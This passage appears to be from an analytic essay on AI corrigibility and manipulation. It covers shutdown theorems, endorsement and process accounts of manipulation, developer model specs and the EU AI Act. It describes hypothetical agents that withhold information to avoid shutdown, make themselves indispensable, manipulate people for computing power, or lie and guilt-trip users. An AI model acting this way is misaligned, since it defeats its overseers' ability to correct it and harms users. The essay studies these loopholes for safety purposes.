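One direction of the proof starts with an obedient agent that ensures the person is vigilant, then changes her goal and behaviour only in ways that keep her vigilant. The agent stays obedient, because obedience depends on what it does once she asks for shutdown, whatever her reason for asking. When shutdown is better, she asks for it and gets it. In all other situations, letting the agent continue is at least as good as shutting it down. So on average she does at least as well as she would with shutdown.

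For the other direction, suppose that the agent doesn't ensure vigilance. Then in some situation the human needs to ask for shutdown and doesn't. We give her the same goal as before, except that she now loses a large amount α if the agent keeps running in a situation where she needs to stop it. This doesn't change where she is vigilant or the value of shutdown, so if α is large enough, the agent does worse than shutdown. For example, the chatbot that persuades everyone to continue breaks even when an unwanted conversation reduces utility by 1, but if the reduction is α, the expected utility is (1 − α)/2, which is negative for any α above 1.

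Now suppose the agent is disobedient. For example, a chatbot might ignore any shutdown request made after midnight, though its user has never made one then. We change her behaviour so that she requests shutdown after midnight, and change her goal so that she loses α whenever the agent ignores a shutdown request. Again, a large enough α makes the agent worse than shutdown.

The conditions have to hold with probability 1 because the theorem allows goals with stakes of any size. Suppose a user fails to stop the agent when she should in one of every thousand conversations, and gains 1 from each of the others. If the one failure loses her more than 999, she does worse than with shutdown. If we considered only a stated set of goals with moderate stakes, as Turner's definition allows, an agent could sometimes undermine the user's vigilance and still be non-obstructive.

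The theorem is also narrower than Turner's definition in that it leaves out how a person's goal can affect the attention she pays to the agent. Carey and Everitt note that she might pay less attention if she had a different goal. Turner's comparison includes such changes if that goal is in the set, because pol(P) covers how carefully she would watch.

### What the conditions let through

The two definitions also use different baselines. Turner compares what happens with the AI to what would happen if it were never switched on. Carey and Everitt compare it to what would happen if the AI were shut down after making its first choice, and the AI can use that choice to make itself indispensable.

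Suppose an agent converts all of a company's records into a format that only it can read. The company would have scored 0 without the agent, but now it scores −3 if the agent keeps running and −10 if it shuts down. The managers are right not to ask for shutdown, so they are vigilant, and the agent would obey them if they asked. The agent passes the theorem's test because −3 is better than −10, but it is obstructive by Turner's comparison because −3 is worse than 0. Carey and Everitt recognised this loophole and added a condition called caution to close it. The agent fails that condition because shutting it down would leave the company at −10.

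They also admit that an agent can meet all three conditions and still manipulate people about other things. It might influence someone's mood, preferences or instructions on matters unrelated to shutdown, as long as it brings benefits that outweigh the harm. In their example, an agent cures cancer and manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person wouldn't shut it down, because she is better off on balance, and the agent might even manipulate her into being vigilant.

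They claim that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. This seems too strong for withheld information. Suppose an agent manages a woman's savings, and its plan is equally likely to gain her 4 or lose her 1. Only the agent knows which. If it told her, she would stop the bad plan and expect 0.5 × 4 = 2. If it says nothing, she lets it continue and expects 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Since 1.5 is more than 0, she is vigilant given what she knows, yet by keeping quiet the agent avoids the shutdown it would otherwise face half the time. If the bad plan lost her 5, she would expect −0.5, and vigilance would require her to request shutdown when the agent says nothing. The conditions therefore stop an agent from hiding so much that she would do better without it, but it may still hide things she would want to know.

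Vigilance is harder to measure than to define, because both vigilance and caution depend on the person's true utility function. If designers knew that function, they could build an agent to maximise it directly and would have much less need for the person's instructions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits in front of the person, or tools that inspect an agent's internal workings for signs of lying. They expect existing methods to fall short in some cases, because ensuring vigilance with probability 1 is such a strict requirement. The result also holds only for a particular person, so an agent that keeps an expert vigilant may not keep her teenage son vigilant.

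Obedience doesn't depend on anyone's values, but designers still have to define what counts as shutting down. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and it achieves little if the system has already passed its work to other agents.

### Later work on corrigibility

Formal work since then has mostly made progress on obedience. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an assistant five separate scores, weighted from highest to lowest priority, for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the best policy always waits for approval and never lies.

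But the truthfulness score depends only on whether every statement the assistant makes is true. An assistant gets a perfect score if it says nothing, or if it truthfully reports last year's profits to a woman whose savings it is about to lose. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi uses Carey and Everitt's result and assumes that the overseer is vigilant. The proof does not apply if selective truths stop the overseer from being vigilant.

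He also models gradual loss of control over many rounds, using a meter that rises according to the risk the designer assigns to each action. As with Turner's 60% manipulation, someone has to decide in advance how much control a given piece of persuasion takes away.

*Corrigibility Transformation* also addresses only obedience, so the other two conditions depend on the goal it modifies. Designers who use the method must therefore choose a goal that already gives the agent a reason to keep people informed.

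*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) puts non-deception outside its scope. It keeps the rule that, in stated circumstances, an agent must not try to prevent shutdown requests. It drops the rule against causing them, on the grounds that an agent might rightly encourage people to shut it down if its actions would lead to catastrophe. The agent could do this with an honest warning or by frightening people with a false one, and the remaining rule doesn't distinguish between them.

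*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) addresses manipulation more directly, but it offers a research plan, not a theorem. It proposes training AI models whose single overriding goal is to empower a designated person, the principal, to guide and correct them. The models should accept correction without resisting, deceiving or manipulating the principal. The paper lists short stories that could be used as training material, each labelled as an example or a counterexample of the desired behaviour, but it doesn't define manipulation. The protection doesn't extend to everyone. In one story labelled as an example of the desired behaviour, armed men come looking for the principal, and the agent misleads them without quite lying.

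In another story, the principal gets drunk every Friday, which leaves him less able to correct the agent. The agent could secretly give him a drug that would make him stop drinking, and it expects he would later be glad. It decides against this, partly because it might shift power from him to itself. Instead, it suggests that he stop, offers him the drug openly and explains its reasons. He refuses, as the agent predicted, and keeps drinking.

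## Second view: steering is legitimate if the person would endorse it on reflection

In Potham and Harms's story, the drinker refused the drug, but after six months sober he might have thanked the agent for giving it to him anyway. Anyone who judges influence by reflective endorsement has to decide how much that expected gratitude counts.

### The case for asking the person

People often ask others to steer them. A runner pays a coach to shout at her through the last kilometre. A man sets his phone to repeat a reminder until he takes his blood pressure pills, and parents send a bored nine-year-old to a violin teacher in the hope that she will come to enjoy it. The coach uses neither force nor rational persuasion, because his shouting gives the runner no new reason to keep going. He therefore manipulates her on the rough definition. Hardly anyone would object, so influencing someone's choices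 can't be wrong in itself.

Turner's comparison doesn't work well for the coach. If the set of goals S includes walking home early, the coach obstructs that goal, and the comparison counts it equally with finishing a marathon. The runner doesn't count them equally, because she hired the coach knowing that she would want to walk home and hoping she wouldn't give in. The violin teacher is an even harder case, since she changes what the child wants and Turner's comparison holds the goal fixed. But once the child grows up, she can say whether she is glad she had the lessons.

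The endorsement test also leaves the judgment to the person being steered. In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that many people object to seatbelt laws and similar paternalism because they think individuals know best what fits their own values. Those who don't know best can still learn from their mistakes, and perhaps they have a right to make them. Someone who judges a coach's steering by whether the runner would endorse it doesn't have to claim that running is good for her.

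Sunstein thinks we can define manipulation before deciding whether it is wrong. He would say that a doctor who manipulates a patient for the sake of the patient's health is still manipulating them, even though it might be the right thing to do. If he is right, the person's endorsement is a better test of whether manipulation is acceptable than of whether something counts as manipulation.

### Desires about desires

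Harry Frankfurt supplied the basic idea in a 1971 article, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. People want things, and they also want to have some desires and be rid of others. Frankfurt compares three drug addicts. One hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to stop, so when he takes the drug, he is moved by a force he doesn't regard as his own. Another is happy to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. By this standard, a coach who gets a runner out of bed strengthens a desire she wants to act on, while a game that keeps her up until three in the morning strengthens one she doesn't.

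Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only one more desire. A teenager who has looked at too many pictures of models may wish that she didn't want dinner, and it is hard to see why this wish represents her better than her hunger does. Frankfurt also held that it doesn't matter how a person came to identify with a desire. This makes his view hard to use in a theory of manipulation, because a manipulator may have produced both the desire and the person's identification with it.

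Gerald Dworkin tried to close that gap in the 1970s by requiring that a person identify with her desires independently, and not as a result of manipulation, deception or withheld information. This seems right as an account of autonomy, but using it to define manipulation by endorsement is circular, because we would have to know what manipulation is before we could tell whose endorsement counts.

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin described autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. He used the example of Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begged to be let go. The ropes kept him from doing what he wanted while the sirens sang, but he had chosen to be tied up.

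In 1991 John Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the way it developed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect on this process clearly and without self-deception. He later changed the test to whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how it arose, unable to accept it as part of her life story.

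The two versions can give different results. Suppose a dentist learns at forty that her parents, who were also dentists, hid her acceptance letter from a drama school. She would have resisted at the time if she had known, so her wish to be a dentist fails the 1991 condition. But she likes her patients and doesn't want to stop, so that wish may pass the later one, even if she is angry with her parents.

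Richard Thaler and Sunstein brought a similar standard into public policy with *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or greatly changing what they cost. In their best-known example, a school cafeteria puts fruit where children will see it before the cake. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This phrase could refer to what people think now or to what they would think in better conditions. Elsewhere, they describe bad decisions as ones that people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control, a combination no real person has.

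### Four tests that share a name

People who appeal to endorsement can mean at least four different things:

- Consent beforehand: the person agreed to this kind of influence before it began.
- Approval afterwards: she approves once it has happened.
- Approval under ideal information: she would approve of the result if she knew all the relevant facts and had time to think.
- Approval of the method: she would approve of how the influence worked if she saw it in full.

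Odysseus relied on consent. Thaler and Sunstein's description of bad decisions suggests ideal information, and Christman's conditions are closest to approval of the method.

Three invented cases show how much the tests differ. In the first, a man asks a coaching program to nag him whenever he skips a run and to bring up his father's heart attack if he skips two. In the second, a woman chats with a character in an app, and whenever she says goodnight, the character replies that it will sit alone in the dark until she comes back. She usually stays another half hour. The third is the shopping agent that talks every customer into blue shoes.

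| Case | Consent beforehand | Approval afterwards | Approval under ideal information | Approval of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise coach | Yes | Perhaps not that morning, probably yes a month later | Yes, unless running is bad for him | Yes, since he chose it |
| App that makes leaving feel guilty | No, she agreed only to chat | Mixed, since she may have enjoyed the half hour | No, if she would rather have slept | Probably no |
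| Agent that sells everyone blue shoes | No, she asked for help buying shoes | Often yes, since she thinks she picked them | No if she wanted red or green, yes if she wanted blue | Probably no, whatever colour she wanted |

The coach does well throughout, which supports the whole approach. But his case also shows that consent goes out of date. If the man tears a ligament in March, his instructions from January no longer justify much. Consent can also cover more than the person understood. The woman may have ticked a box that allowed "personalised reminders", but she didn't agree to be made to feel cruel at bedtime.

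The easiest test for the blue shoe agent to pass is whether customers approve of their choice afterwards. In the eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most readers who had kept a book still kept it after they learned which titles were sponsored. Customers might also keep their blue shoes, because the shoes are comfortable and they are already wearing them. A capable agent might have shaped their approval as well as their choice.

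The ideal information standard, as stated above, concerns only the result. Sunstein describes a beach hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out $90 of compulsory fees. A guest who would have paid $290 anyway has no complaint about where she is staying, but she may still resent the advertisement. Likewise, the customer who always wanted blue shoes got what she would have chosen if she had known all the facts, but the agent would have treated her the same way if she had wanted red.

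Approval of the method handles both cases better, and it seems the most plausible of the four tests for AI agents. It has a different weakness, because people can object to a method for bad reasons. A man who despises his doctor may be furious to learn that his wife's sensible advice about salt came from the doctor. The doctor gave him accurate evidence, so this was rational persuasion by any ordinary standard. Christman's requirement of clear reflection might exclude the man's objection, but only if spite counts as a failure to think clearly. Other people would approve of nearly any method. A man who loves flattery could see exactly how an agent uses it on him and still want it to continue.

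A gambler who asked an agent to find him a casino at midnight gave his consent, but he would have withdrawn it by breakfast. A designer who relies on consent has to act on the request, while one who relies on later approval has to give priority to the man's regret. Frankfurt would ask which desire the man wanted to act on when he typed the request, though the man might well have been unable to say.

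### What developers have written down

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and both documents draw on endorsement.

Anthropic uses nearly the same words as Turner. *Claude's Constitution* tells the company's model, Claude, not to flatter people or to encourage excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in their genuine interest. It says reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". A user who needs a short program may not want to learn programming, so Claude can write it for her. The case is different if she has said she wants to become a better programmer. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

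This test depends mostly on what the person would approve of on reflection, which Claude has to estimate. Anthropic limits that estimate in two ways. First, it asks Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude should voice its concern and then try to fix it the user's way. Second, it asks Claude to draw on what people have generally learned about being a good presence in someone's life. They recognize flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralizing and paternalism as disrespectful. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them, not because they feel compelled to.

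Someone still has to make the hard judgements under a written standard of this kind. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) similarly says that relationships with assistants should preserve autonomy and avoid "unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". Nearly everyone can agree to that, including people who disagree about which dependence is unwarranted.

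OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The app character that sits in the dark would break that commitment if the extra half hour does the woman no good.

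OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, including human agency. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the commitment on manipulation unchanged. A new passage addresses reflective endorsement with the example of a user who is about to send an angry email. The model can point out that he might regret it on reflection and help him think, but it must not treat its prediction of what he might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI's reason is that a model that privately decides what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own.

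So OpenAI lets the model use predicted endorsement as a reason to raise a point, but not as permission to act. The agent in the story about the drinker followed the same rule when it offered the drug openly. Even when the prediction is right, the rule means that some people will send the email and regret it. But a model that acted on its predictions would be hard to correct, since its users might never learn what they would otherwise have done.

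OpenAI also had to decide which request the model should follow when a person's requests conflict. Suppose a user has asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should ask him once and then place the order if he confirms that he is making an exception. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask, because the original request was about his own impulses. Mowshowitz finds this rule workable but thinks people should be able to set stricter limits on themselves, at least ones that take real effort to undo. He has a point, since a crew following OpenAI's rule would have untied Odysseus as soon as he confirmed that he wanted to be released.

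Elsewhere, OpenAI relies on keeping the influence visible. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that if a user comparing job offers once mentioned that she likes predictable hours, the model can take this into account, provided that it shows her the assumption and lets her correct it. The model can also argue from a political perspective if a user explicitly asks. It shouldn't guess from his politics that he would like a slanted answer and then give him one without telling him. He might well have approved of the slant, but OpenAI requires the model to have his consent rather than predict his approval.

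These are statements of intent. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported, and Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers, using AI judges to rate how well responses followed the developers' own written rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's document, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's but scored lower on some important rules, including the one about avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, both companies have since rewritten their rules, and the main comparison used each company's own model as the judge. Rating a response against a written rule also doesn't show whether the user would have endorsed the influence.

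### Sugden's objection: there may be nothing to consult

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people have the settled preferences that Thaler and Sunstein want to serve. In a 2016 article, he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux argued that many economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent would always know whether it wanted fruit or cake if the shell didn't distort its choices. The three found no psychological theory that explains how this inner agent would form its preferences.

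Sugden argues that perfect reasoning may not determine which choice a person would endorse. Suppose a man chooses cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. If he reasoned perfectly and knew all the facts about sugar, but his feelings were unchanged, the sight of the cake might still make him want it. An economist might call one of his choices a mistake, but he wouldn't have made any error of logic. Sugden also doubts the usual view of self-control, in which the resolution to eat fruit expresses the real person and the appetite for cake does not. He would rather give people opportunities to get whatever they may turn out to want, and let them be responsible for their choices.

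If Sugden is right, the test of ideal information often gives no answer. A customer may walk into the shoe shop with no view about colour. One honest salesman could leave her happy with red shoes and another with green, and she would have no underlying preference between them.

Sunstein replied in 2018 that some people know what they want and need help getting it, like a driver who uses satellite navigation to reach an address, and that others have a self-control problem they admit to. He thought both groups were large. He conceded that in other cases people would be content with whatever a nudge produced, or the nudge itself would shape their preferences, so one couldn't determine which nudge was best by their own judgement. For these cases he suggested looking at what informed people choose when they choose actively, or looking directly at people's welfare, which gives up the idea that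 the person's own judgement decides.

In a 2009 article, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already proposed a way to do without the inner agent. They counted one option as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, however the two are presented. A customer who picks the red pair over the blue in every shop layout has a settled preference, while one who picks whichever pair is nearest the door has none. An observer can then say that the agent wronged the first customer without inventing a preference for the second.

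The result depends on which presentations we count. If we count the agent's ten-minute talk, every customer chooses blue in at least one presentation, so nobody has a settled preference for red. Bernheim and Rangel would let us exclude situations in which people misunderstand their options. But that exclusion might not cover an agent that tells no lies and leaves its customers with a correct idea of what is in the shop. To exclude its talk, we would first have to decide that the talk was a bad influence, which is what we wanted to use the test to decide. Dworkin's condition had the same problem.

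A better reply is that people can object to a method even when they had no view about the result. The woman with no opinion on colour might be content with blue shoes and still dislike learning that the agent says whatever it takes to sell them. Sugden's argument is much weaker against a standard based on approval of the method than against one based on approval under ideal information. It may still have some force, since the same person could call a coach encouraging or a bully depending on how somebody describes him.

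### Approval that nobody can observe

Even where there is a fact about what someone would endorse, it can be impossible to find out. Sunstein writes that doctors found his father had an incurable brain tumour and about a year to live. His mother told her husband that he was basically fine and made Sunstein keep the secret. Sunstein doesn't know whether she was wrong. She would have had to tell her husband the truth to find out whether he would approve of not knowing it.

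She could have asked him years earlier, in general terms, whether he would want to know. His answer would be evidence of prior consent, but healthy people may be poor judges of what they would want when dying. She could have asked other patients, but they weren't her husband. These substitutes may be the best anyone can do, but each replaces ideal approval with something easier to get.

Comparing groups can tell us a little more. Return to the shoe shop, where equal numbers of customers want red, blue and green, and suppose that 300 of them visit the honest adviser. Of these, 100 buy blue, counting the adviser's occasional failures. Another 300 visit the manipulator, and all buy blue. If customers were assigned at random, about 200 of the manipulator's customers would have bought another colour with honest help. The shop then tells all 300 what happened and offers a free exchange, and 60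 accept. That leaves about 140 people who would have chosen differently with honest help but kept the blue shoes. Some have probably grown fond of them, and others can't face another trip to the shop. The numbers don't show how many belong in each group, or which of the 300 customers they are.

The same gap affects an AI that has to predict what a user would endorse. A developer can check the AI's prediction that a user will click on something, because the user either clicks or doesn't. If the AI predicts that she would approve after informed and unhurried thought, but she never thinks it over in that way, no later event shows that the prediction was wrong.

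## Third view: manipulation is a fault in how influence works

On the third view, whether an AI manipulated a user depends on what it said and why it chose those words, regardless of what happened afterwards. A developer can read what the AI said even if they can't observe what the user would endorse.

Suppose a man has ignored a lump in his neck for months. His health assistant tells him that his insurance will stop paying for scans on Friday. This is false, but he gets a scan on Thursday, and the doctors find a cancer early enough to cure it. The lie raised his attainable utility for nearly any goal he might have over the next thirty years, and he is very glad he went. He may still be furious when he learns that there was no deadline. The assistant could have told him that such lumps are sometimes cancer, which was the real reason to go, and let him decide.

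Most philosophers would take his side, at least in part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people defend the claim that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. A more common position is that manipulation always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. On that view, the assistant might have been right to lie if nothing else would have got the man to the clinic, though an honest way would have been better. Someone who judges only by outcomes can reply that the man's anger and his distrust of the next warning are themselves bad outcomes, which may be true. But if he never finds out about the lie, he will feel neither, and many people would still say that the assistant owed him the truth.

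Judging the process is also practical, because a tester can catch a false deadline in a conversation with a pretend patient before any real patient sees it. Google DeepMind's experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how much people change as a result. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) suggests that someone other than the person talking to an AI could rate its behaviour, since the AI may already have manipulated that person.

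The wording of a message doesn't always show whether it is manipulative. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives the example of "you promised to give it to me!", which can be a guilt trip or a fair complaint about a broken promise. An inspector also needs to know what the speaker was doing with the sentence, and philosophers disagree about what to look for.

### Hidden influence

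Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences a person's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes decisions. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Some of these weaknesses are common to most people, such as the tendency to follow a crowd, while others are specific to one person at one moment. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described an ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements at them.

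Under this definition, some nudges are manipulative and others aren't. A nutrition label works in plain sight and helps shoppers think, so it isn't manipulative. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it works on people who don't notice it. Susser and colleagues add that the benefits might still justify it. Some defenders of nudges answer that something has to go at eye level, so choosing the fruit on purpose can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that a passenger on a crowded subway train is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

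Open guilt trips are harder for this account to explain. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who do this are usually trying to hide their tactics and failing. But Mike may not be trying to hide anything, and Janice could probably describe what he is doing.

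Carroll and colleagues also think covertness is probably necessary. They argue that someone who notices an influence has been persuaded if she agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. Neither description fits Janice well, because Mike offered her no evidence about New York and left her free to go. The app character that says it will sit alone in the dark until its user comes back is a similar case, since the user can see that the line is meant to keep her there.

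Klenk's second objection concerns a car salesman who asks a buyer to imagine his colleagues' faces when they see him in the more expensive model. If manipulation has to stay hidden, the salesman manipulates a buyer who doesn't see through this but not one who does, even though he does the same thing to both. The definition also encourages governments to train people to spot tricks rather than restrain the people who use them. Its defenders could require only an attempt to hide the influence, which would make the salesman a manipulator in both cases but wouldn't help with the case of Mike.

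Susser and colleagues believe the deeper harm of online manipulation is to people's autonomy. A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous and that anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to show it with evidence.

### Faulty mental states

In a 1996 paper, the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unjustified jealousy. The health assistant gave its patient a false belief. A shopping agent that keeps mentioning a customer's new office might make her focus far too much on what her colleagues will think of her shoes, without giving her any false beliefs.

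In Barnhill's story, Mike sincerely thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. Whether he is manipulating her depends on whose ideals we use. Noggle's 1996 version goes by what the influencer regards as faulty, so Mike isn't manipulating her. Other philosophers ask whether the guilt really is excessive, and on their version he may be manipulating her. An AI may have no opinion about which emotions are fitting, in which case we can only use the second version.

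Nagging is a difficulty for both versions. A teenager asks for a new phone at breakfast, in the car and during the news, until her parents buy one. They have no false beliefs and their irritation is appropriate, but most people would call this manipulation. Noggle tried to cover such cases in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020). In the 2025 version of his account, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be a faulty mental state or a choice against one's own better judgement, such as smoking after deciding not to. The parents would then be manipulated because they know they shouldn't buy the phone and give in anyway.

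Some parents surely do make a mistake. Others correctly judge that a quiet month is worth the price of a phone, so they make no mistake, even though their daughter has done exactly the same thing to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as an open question whether Noggle's explanation of pressure will convince people.

Klenk raises a different problem with the example of a website owner who uses a program that shows visitors different versions of a page and automatically keeps the one that sells best. That version might make it very tiresome to cancel a subscription. The owner wanted sales and may never have looked at the page, so he wasn't trying to put anyone into a faulty state of mind. Whether manipulation must be intended is a wider dispute, but a definition that requires intent will miss much of what automated systems do.

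### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and doesn't care whether that method reveals to that person any reasons they have for doing so. The website owner, Mike and the teenager all fit this description. Klenk later replaced "careless" with "indifferent", because many manipulators plan with great care.

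The condition concerns the method, so a manipulator can care a good deal about the other person. The health assistant may have wanted the man to see a doctor because he had a very good reason to. But it chose the false deadline because deadlines work, and he learned nothing about the lump from it. Parents of small children often count as manipulators for the same reason. Klenk accepts this because he uses the word "manipulation" neutrally and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible.

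In the blog post *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) extends the account to systems that have no intentions by asking what an influence is for. YouTube's "watch next" feature, for example, serves to keep people watching. It may offer someone an extremist video because such offers hold people's attention, regardless of whether that person has any reason to watch it.

The same post describes the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks that is the best way to win. She would shout instead if that worked better. Klenk considers someone like her manipulative. But her voters hear ordinary rational persuasion, and it is hard to see what this speech did to them, though her motives may be a good reason to distrust her next one.

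A language model may be in the politician's position. If human raters rewarded it for answers they liked, and they liked clear explanations, then it explains things because explaining earned a reward. Klenk admits that his criterion could classify all generative AI as manipulative, and the criterion would then be useless for telling good systems from bad ones. He suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have given the same user if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A difference between the two would be a sign that the system is indifferent to revealing reasons.

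The two messages are very different in the case of the lump but may be identical in the case of the politician. She would then not count as manipulative under the comparison, even though she does under the definition. That makes the comparison more useful than the definition for judging an AI's messages, though somebody still has to decide what a reason-revealing message would have contained.

Because every definition so far has a counterexample, Cohen concludes that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions fits manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees, depending on features such as how far the influence exploits someone's vulnerabilities and how openly it works.

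### Four features and a wide definition

Carroll and colleagues don't choose a definition either. Their survey describes four features that a definition might include, and the difficulty of measuring each.

The first is incentive. Researchers can look for one with a causal influence diagram, a chart with arrows from an AI's decisions, through what they affect, to its reward. Suppose the character's remarks affect how guilty the app's user feels, her guilt affects how long she stays, and longer chats earn more reward. The system then has an incentive to make her feel guilty. The incentive doesn't prove that the system has learned to do so, and an untrained system with random settings could conceivably manipulate someone by chance. But changing the incentive could stop the behaviour from developing.

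In the survey, a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour serves its objective. This definition would distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident, but researchers have no agreed way to measure intent.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her. The obvious way to measure it is to ask her, but she may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt her to say she noticed something.

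Judging whether an AI harmed someone requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and people's views change even without an AI. Some researchers try to estimate these natural changes and use them as the baseline. But suppose a man would have drifted to the political right without a recommender system, and with it his views stay the same. Whether the system harmed him is a political question. Designers can't avoid such questions by treating all influence as manipulation, because a program that chooses maths exercises for pupils is supposed to change what they believe.

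Kenton and colleagues wrote a definition that leaves out both intent and harm. An AI's message is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the AI, for at least one of these reasons:

- the message bypassed her rational deliberation
- it gave her a faulty mental state
- it put her under pressure, because the AI would impose a cost if she didn't do what it said.

Benefit can be judged by the system's training objective. The condition is meant to pick out behaviour that training encourages and exclude errors that don't benefit the system.

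The definition covers influence that helps people, such as pictures of diseased lungs that put someone off smoking. Kenton and colleagues made it this broad deliberately, from what they call a "safety/security mindset". They would rather know about every such behaviour and then decide which to prevent, and they take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. They admit that the definition may also cover harmless entertainment, such as a joke that works by briefly making the listener believe something false.

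Klenk objects that a definition this wide places too many requirements on designers. That would be a strong objection if the definition were used to ban behavior, but it is weaker if the definition is used to decide what to investigate, because an assistant that has learned to tell well-meant lies about insurance may well be able to tell harmful ones.

### Where the three views disagree

The table sorts four AI cases by whether the process was sound and whether the person endorses the outcome.

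| | Endorsed outcome | Regretted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process** | A shopping agent shows a customer honest reviews saying that the red shoes fall apart, and she is glad she bought blue. | An agent accurately tells a man who is trying to give up gambling which casino will take his card, and he regrets going. |
| **Faulty process** | A health assistant invents a deadline, and the man is glad that he had the scan. | An app character makes a woman feel guilty for saying goodnight, and she regrets the lost sleep. |

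The three views agree about the honest reviews and the app but disagree about the gambler, because only the endorsement view gives grounds for complaint against an agent that was truthful and did what he asked.

The invented deadline gives the opposite result. It needn't obstruct anyone, since a man who really wanted to avoid doctors would probably have ignored it, and the patient endorses the outcome. But it is plainly manipulation if we judge it by the process. Someone who applies the endorsement view to the method may also call it manipulation, after asking whether the patient would approve of the lie once he saw it in full.

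Obstruction can also occur when the process is sound and people welcome the result. In Collman's example, the AI would trick nobody by mentioning the better plan, and people would want to know about it. Turner's strict rule still forbids the AI to mention the plan, because doing so would slightly set back one of the two goals.

The views also differ on the headphone shopper whose favourite feature Li's program never asked about. The program's single question obstructs him compared with a full set of questions. On Klenk's account, the question is also faulty if the program chose it because it would sell the sponsored pair. Noggle could say that the question drew attention away from what mattered. But a real shopper in his place might be content with his headphones, so asking for his approval afterwards could miss the problem.

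### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, bans some manipulation outright. Under Article 5(1)(a), nobody may market or use an AI system that meets three conditions together:

- **Technique.** The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- **Distorted behaviour.** The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", which leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
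- **Significant harm.** This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

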